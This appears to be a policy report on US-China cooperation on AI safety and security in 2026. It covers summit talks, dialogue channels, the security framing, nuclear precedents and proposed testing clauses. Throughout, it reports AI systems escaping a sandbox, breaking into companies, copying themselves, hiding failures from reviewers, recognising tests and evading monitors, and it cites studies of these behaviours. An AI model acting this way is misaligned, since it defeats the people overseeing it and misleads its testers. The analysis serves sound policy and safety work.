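In prepared remarks on 10 November, before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as well as ways to keep human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carries the speech. This was the first time in the 2026 talks that a senior American official had publicly promised something close to shared test methods. The exchange could cover deception and models' refusal to shut down, though he mentioned neither.

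It is unclear who would carry out joint technical work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution with both the skill to evaluate models and authority over national security. The American centre has the skill, but Bessent's Treasury Department leads the talks.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific economic summit. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address its security risks together and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's phrase about human control resembles the one TC260 had used in its framework two months earlier, so he may have meant runaway systems, though the phrase could also apply to weapons.

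After returning home, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should start without them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report of the interview, does not mention an exchange of test methods. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

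| Meeting in 2026 | Commitments in writing | What officials said |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | None on AI in the American fact sheet | China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue; Bessent spoke of keeping models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September | Both governments: a dialogue, another exchange in November and a channel for incidents | Bessent had proposed notification of incidents that could threaten national security |
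| Shenzhen, November | None reported | Bessent expected an exchange of testing practices beforehand, and afterwards described an agreement on military decisions |

Bessent is the source for nearly everything in the right-hand column that goes beyond a promise to talk. He took part in the negotiations and had no obvious reason to invent an agreement, but his account is oral and comes from one side, so the other side could give a different one. The exchange of testing practices, which was still only expected at the start of December, is the item to watch because it would be the track's first technical result.

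The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have also held a long series of unofficial talks on AI and national security, which continued through the worst periods between the US and Chinese governments. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the organisers say that both countries feared AI could cause unintended escalation. This concern overlaps with misalignment when a system acts without orders, but the talks are mainly about crises between states. Participants use them to try out ideas before governments take them up, and the talks involve no testing of AI models.

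### Whether the renamings changed anything

| Channel | Misalignment on the agenda | Furthest degree reached | Change since the renamings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Yes | Common evidence, close to agreed priorities | None; still uses "safety" |
| Singapore Consensus | Yes | Agreed priorities | Drafted after the British renaming |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Yes | Agreed priorities | None in form; more on deception |
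| Co-authored papers | In some | Shared methods | None apparent |
| Network of institutes | Only indirectly | Shared methods and results, without China | New name and a British coordinator |
| UK-China dialogue | Unconfirmed | None shown | Began three months after the British renaming |
| US-China dialogue | Possibly, under "incidents" | Exchange of incident reports, promised only | Treasury and trade officials took over |
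| Brookings-Tsinghua talks | Only indirectly | None shown | None apparent |

The US-China dialogue changed most. Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva meeting, but by 2026 trade negotiators were coordinating AI issues, according to a Fudan University centre citing Reuters. The centre considered this practical because the trade teams met often and had a stable line of communication. It also expected the talks to lean towards trade and export controls, although Bessent then kept chip controls out of the September meeting.

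The American institute's new name is unlikely to have caused any of this, and events seem to have influenced the two governments more. The pause in talks began while the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute, as no second session followed Geneva in the last eight months of Biden's term. The talks revived after April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model showed cyber abilities that worried officials in both countries. In September, the two governments agreed on an incident channel after AI agents had broken into real companies.

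The scientists' channels changed least, and scientists refer to misalignment by name in them. They already did so in 2024, when the Beijing red lines included deception. In the official dialogues, governments use broader terms such as "risks", "incidents" and "human control", which can include misalignment but don't commit anyone to work on it.

### Testing without an invitation

No channel yet lets the two sides test each other's models, but one-sided testing is common. NIST has evaluated models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and the UK institute was testing Moonshot's Kimi K3 when the model got around the sandbox. Neither needed China's permission, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download. Chinese researchers have also tested American models this way. In December 2024 a Fudan team reported that Meta's open Llama model created a separate running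 copy of itself in half of its trials, and that Alibaba's Qwen did so in nine out of ten.

Chinese testers have a harder time examining the strongest American models, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep theirs closed and restrict access in China (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026). A British tester can examine Kimi K3 for as long as necessary, while a laboratory in Shanghai has to learn about OpenAI's runaway agents mostly from what OpenAI and its victims choose to publish.

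Tests run by one side can find misalignment, as the Kimi K3 case shows, but they do less to fix it, because only the developer can change how the next version is trained. The UK institute could email Moonshot a full description of how K3 got out, and Moonshot could reply with what its engineers had found in the training. They could exchange results on misalignment this way without waiting for a summit.

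## Does a security framing help or hinder joint work?

A security framing presents misalignment as a danger to the state, so that the officials who handle such dangers take charge of it. That could bring the subject money and the attention of presidents, who take an interest in threats but seldom in software faults. It could also bring secrecy. Engineers who find a fault in a rival's software can often just tell the rival. But if their governments regard the fault as a threat to national security, lawyers and intelligence officials will want to see the message first, and the engineers may never send it.

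The security framing doesn't depend on an institute's name. The American centre works mostly on national security, although neither of its newer names includes the word "security". Most of the arguments below are therefore about who handles misalignment and under what rules, and only some are about vocabulary.

### Why leaders listen

In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* reported that AI was at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' meeting because of fear of catastrophic risks. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, had suggested that governments might make more progress with a narrower approach focused on security risks. That seems sensible, because governments disagree about what counts as a biased answer but share an interest in keeping runaway AI agents out of their power grids.

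Loss of control fits the argument for joint work well because, unlike the theft of a weapon, it benefits no state. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that because the danger is shared, Washington should work with China on risk while still competing vigorously.

However, the Atlantic Council wrote of risks "to humanity", which is how people talked about AI safety before 2025. Leaders evidently needed a threat, but it is less clear whether it had to be described as a "security" threat.

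### Misalignment as a military problem

*Off Target*, a March 2026 working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, treats misalignment as a national security problem in its own right. It begins with ordinary unreliability, such as the timing error that stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in 1991. Engineers can find such errors by tracing a program's rules, but a neural network learns its behaviour from data and has no such rules to trace.

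CNAS explains why misalignment is worse than unreliability. Making an unreliable system more capable usually helps, but if a targeting system has learned to pick the wrong targets, making it more capable only makes it better at finding them. Testing may also miss the problem. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right. A misaligned system may also pursue its wrong objective steadily and resist correction, so its errors accumulate.

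A defence ministry would probably find the comparison with sabotage most useful. CNAS points out that many tools that detect tampering also detect misalignment, so a ministry that already pays people to look for backdoors has a reason to pay for alignment research. CNAS recommended that the American centre add alignment to its work, including strategic deception and covert communication by models. It also wanted agencies to run exercises in which a team plays a model working against its operators.

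The Defense Department's January 2026 strategy stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". CNAS replied in the department's own terms, arguing that the "decisive edge" would go to whoever could deploy systems they could rely on.

This argument supports doing the research but not sharing it, because if trustworthy AI wins wars, the United States has a reason to keep the methods for producing it from China. CNAS proposes a partial solution, which is to build tools that let developers prove how they trained a model without revealing trade secrets. Part of the purpose is to let the United States offer other countries credible assurances.

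### Talks without trust

Washington could also gain from sharing safety techniques with Beijing while distrusting it. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own reasons, whatever the other does, and talks help both do it better. Sheehan would have them share approaches to testing whether a model can intentionally evade its operator's control. He thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use a technique that made models 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Nobody can measure either quantity that precisely, but the principle is to share techniques that improve safety much more than capability.

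Sheehan expects American officials to notice, over several meetings, whether their Chinese counterparts have thought hard about a risk and built anything to deal with it, though he does not expect the Americans to believe Chinese promises. Without such contact, each side will assume the other is ignoring safety in order to win.

Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du make a similar case in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026). They argue that the United States can benefit from cooperation without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down, because both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, goes further by proposing shared warning signs with enforceable brakes. Brakes are much harder to agree on than talks,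 since each side would need evidence that the other had applied them. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that his modest approach may not be enough.

### The nuclear precedent

People who favour cooperation often cite permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) studies this kind of cooperation between enemies. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), the sharing was possible because both sides saw the benefit and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the bomb worked.

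AI safety has no equivalent device to hand over, since nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers intend. Safety techniques can also be hard to separate from the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models both better behaved and more useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the nuclear case that it may be safer to avoid technical subjects and discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting instead. It also notes that past contact between experts can make later cooperation possible.

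The history of American nuclear work with China is a closer match. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that this work began soon after the political opening of the early 1970s, when China was a latecomer and eager to learn. In *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, Brandt and Hecker (2023) describe a Stanford programme that ran from 2014 to 2020 and whose subjects included terrorist threats. In 2016 the two governments opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing.

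Official work has since stopped, though experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, blames the halt on strategic competition. Thorpe observes that any diplomatic event between the two countries can become a site of conflict, even when its subject is unrelated to the dispute.

The two countries called this work "nuclear security" both when it flourished and when it stopped. Rivals can therefore cooperate on something they both class as security, but the label did not keep the cooperation going once relations worsened.

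### Secrecy, suspicion and spillover

Critics of the security framing worry most about secrecy, because Chinese researchers cannot build on results they are not allowed to read. The American centre, for example, has stopped publishing reports.

But the UK institute, which has "security" in its name, is the one that still publishes. Its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra appeared within a day of its letter to Burnham. Secrecy seems to depend more on what an institute tests and whom it answers to than on its name. A detailed hacking test is sensitive whatever the institute is called, but a hacker can do little with the finding that a model hid its failures from reviewers. Zhang and Du also point out that reporting a failure puts a company at a disadvantage and may show attackers a weakness.

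The security framing can also lead each side to assess the other's models as threats, as in the American evaluation of DeepSeek. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) criticized Washington and Beijing for spending a week in July arguing about whose models other countries should use, when the more important news was what a model had done. In Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), a report for the state-run Global Times, Chinese experts objected to Americans treating China's AI development as a national security concern. But Chinese officials treat American models the same way, as the state security minister had shown the day before.

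Threat assessment can still produce useful findings, such as Kimi K3's way of getting around the British sandbox. It would be fairer to run the same test on domestic models and publish both results. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) similarly thought people should take Anthropic's warning from that September seriously without using it as cover for escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

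A more technical objection is that good tests reveal how to get the most out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". Evaluators found the instruction useful for measuring a model's best performance, and developers then built it into their products. A precise test of a dangerous ability can also guide someone trying to create it. This risk is real, but it varies a great deal between kinds of research. A rival learns much less from a test of whether an agent lies about its work than from a test of how well it writes exploits.

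Finally, other disputes may make joint work harder. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, meaning training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. China called the accusation "groundless", as Lim and Kok report. This dispute is especially awkward for joint testing because a Chinese laboratory checking an American model for deception would have to send it thousands of prompts and keep the answers, which could look a lot like distillation to the American company.

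The talks continued after the accusation. Bessent met He Lifeng 12 days later, and the incident channel followed within the week. Sheehan wants to keep the subjects separate and thinks American officials should walk away if their counterparts offer safety measures in exchange for chips. That separation may not last, as George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that future meetings could take up distillation.

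### One clause, two readings

A shared word can bring two delegations together and lets each call the meeting a success at home, but it doesn't establish what either should test.

Nuclear specialists dealt with this problem by using separate terms. In English, nuclear safety is mainly about accidents, and nuclear security is mainly about theft and sabotage. Chinese specialists call the first he anquan (核安全) and the second he anbao (核安保). Chinese has no settled pair of terms for AI safety and AI security.

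Suppose the two governments drafted this clause, invented here as an example:

> The Parties shall exchange the results of AI security tests and shall promptly notify each other of serious AI security incidents.

The Chinese text would say rengong zhineng anquan, and both delegations could sign it in good faith.

| Part of the clause | How a Chinese internet regulator might read it | How an American national security official might read it |
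|---|---|---|
| "AI security tests" | Tests of a chatbot's answers, including those on forbidden political subjects | Tests of help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons |
| "Serious incidents" | A popular service spreads illegal content or a damaging rumour | An AI system damages critical infrastructure |
| What to send | Pass rates under the content standard | A summary of hacking scores, if secrecy rules allow |

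The Americans would receive figures on political speech they had no use for, and might resent being asked to report what their own chatbots said about Taiwan. The Chinese would receive a short summary of weapons tests. The clause would not require either side to report that a model had deceived its testers. Officials on both sides could choose to include deception, since TC260's latest framework covers it and CNAS has urged the American centre to do so.

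A clearer version would describe the behaviour:

> Each Party shall test the models listed in the annex on tasks that an agent can finish sooner by switching off a monitoring program. The Party shall instruct the agent to leave the program running, and nobody shall prompt it to do otherwise. For each model, the Party shall report the number of runs, the share in which the agent disabled or evaded the monitor, and the share in which it then gave a false account of its actions.

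A narrowly worded reporting agreement could be translated into Chinese without using the word anquan. It would exclude political speech and pathogens, and engineers in either country could judge whether a report was complete.

The new clause would need two safeguards. The first is against models that recognise when they are being tested. CNAS cites some evaluations in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed this awareness, the model misbehaved more. Each side should therefore also report how often a model's reasoning mentioned a test. The second safeguard is that the clause should not punish developers for a model's incriminating reasoning, because CNAS warns that they might respond by training models to hide it. So the clause asks for figures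 and sets no pass mark.

Somebody would have to keep a precise annex up to date, because the next model may deceive its operators in a way the annex does not list. Diplomats may also find a vague promise easier to sign, but they could keep "AI security" in the agreement's title, where it does little harm, and put the behaviours in the annex. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends preparing treaty texts and "red lines" in advance, so that governments can use them quickly after a crisis. A tested measurement would also be much easier to prepare before an accident than in the week after one.

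Burnham's proposed compact partly describes behaviour. Its first guardrail, as published by the Prime Minister's Office, is that "AI does what we want" and that people can notice a failure and intervene. This avoids both "safety" and "security", but "we" is a problem because a chatbot that refuses to discuss Taiwan's democracy may be doing exactly what Beijing wants.

### What each kind of research exposes

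Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which cooperation on AI safety could go wrong for a country. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software. They then rate four areas of work against these risks:

- **Protocols**, such as safety frameworks and common definitions of an incident, carry minimal risk on every count because they mostly write down what both sides already know.
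- **Verification**, meaning ways to check claims about a system, carries minimal risk on capabilities and slightly more on secrets and sabotage.
- **Evaluations** carry up to moderate risk, especially where testers need expert knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks.
- **Infrastructure**, such as shared computers and software, also carries up to moderate risk because people can put it to other uses.

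They conclude that protocols and verification suit rivals best, without ruling out the other two. Applying their four risks specifically to misalignment gives a rough order, from the least exposure to the most:

| Work on misalignment | What a rival could learn | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods for measuring deception or test recognition | Nothing that is not already public | Minimal |
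| Common definitions and forms for incident reports | How the other side classifies failures | Minimal |
| Joint tests of monitoring systems, using open models | Which monitors miss what | Low |
| Tools to verify claims about training | Possibly some details of hardware or data centres | Low to moderate |
| Detailed reviews of real incidents | Weaknesses in a company's models and defences | Moderate |
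| Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities | Ways to improve its own models | Moderate to high |
| Access to unreleased models | Abilities, weaknesses and perhaps ways to copy or tamper with the model | High |

The order doesn't measure the value of the work, because Bucknall and colleagues deliberately left the benefits aside. The work at the top is safe partly because it gives the other side little that is new. A review of why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face would probably teach Chinese researchers more than another paper on measurement.

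Even the safer kinds of joint work need some care. If shared test scenarios leak to developers, the tests may stop working. Jointly written verification software could contain a hidden flaw that lets one side fake its compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying people who find flaws.

The table also gives a fairly strong reason to treat misalignment separately from weapons. Tests for help with pathogens or cyberattacks require sensitive knowledge, while many tests for deception do not. If an agency applies one secrecy rule to everything it calls "AI security", it will restrict the research it could most easily share. A model's ability to copy itself to outside computers is an exception. As CNAS explains, this ability depends heavily on the model's hacking skill, so a realistic test of one is partly a test of the other.

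### The label and the other causes

Rivalry hinders joint work more than vocabulary does. Chatham House describes artificial general intelligence as a prize that each power believes could give it an unmatched advantage, and notes that people use this race to dismiss calls for a slowdown. According to Lim and Kok, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay on 12 September 2026 that also described a Chinese lead as a "grave danger". His concern about China presumably did not depend on the name of the British institute.

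The nuclear case is the best available comparison because official cooperation grew and then stopped while the name stayed the same. In AI, the names changed, but there is no clear link between those changes and either the official talks or membership of the international network.

The law can also hinder joint work. Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers may have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and consult the American list of export-controlled goods and software. Changing a project's title from "security" to "safety" would not exempt it from these rules. But lawmakers wrote many of them because they already saw technology as a security matter, so the security framing, unlike a project's title, is partly responsible for them.

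Staffing is a more mundane obstacle. CNAS notes that the relevant experts work mostly in private companies, and suggests giving some of them security clearances in advance so the government can call on them in a crisis. The companies are also largely missing from the diplomacy. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that the proposed alert system lacked private-sector involvement, although a company would probably be the first to know that its agents had escaped.

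Cooperation has lasted better where officials have less control. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and it kept that position through 2022, the last year in the data Bucknall and colleagues use. This suggests that cooperation depends partly on who runs the work, though it may also have lasted because university researchers handle fewer secrets and seldom have access to unreleased models.

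These causes cannot be separated cleanly, because there have been only a few renamings, and they came as governments were changing their policies and models were becoming much more capable. Canada and Britain could eventually offer a better comparison, since only the Canadian institute still has "safety" in its name. If a Chinese laboratory agreed to a joint test with the Canadians after refusing the same test with the British, the name would be a plausible reason. Neither institute is publicly known to have run such a test. For now, the name looks like a minor cause compared with the rules on who may see and publish results.

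*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs the United States and China on board. Both will be hard to persuade, because Trump has opposed global rules and Chinese experts reject test frameworks that the Americans define alone. Britain can draft the text, though it cannot end the rivalry or rewrite American export law. If the standards that the UK institute promised before the Miami meeting list behaviours to measure, the Americans can call them "AI security" and the Chinese can call them anquan without changing what anybody has to test.
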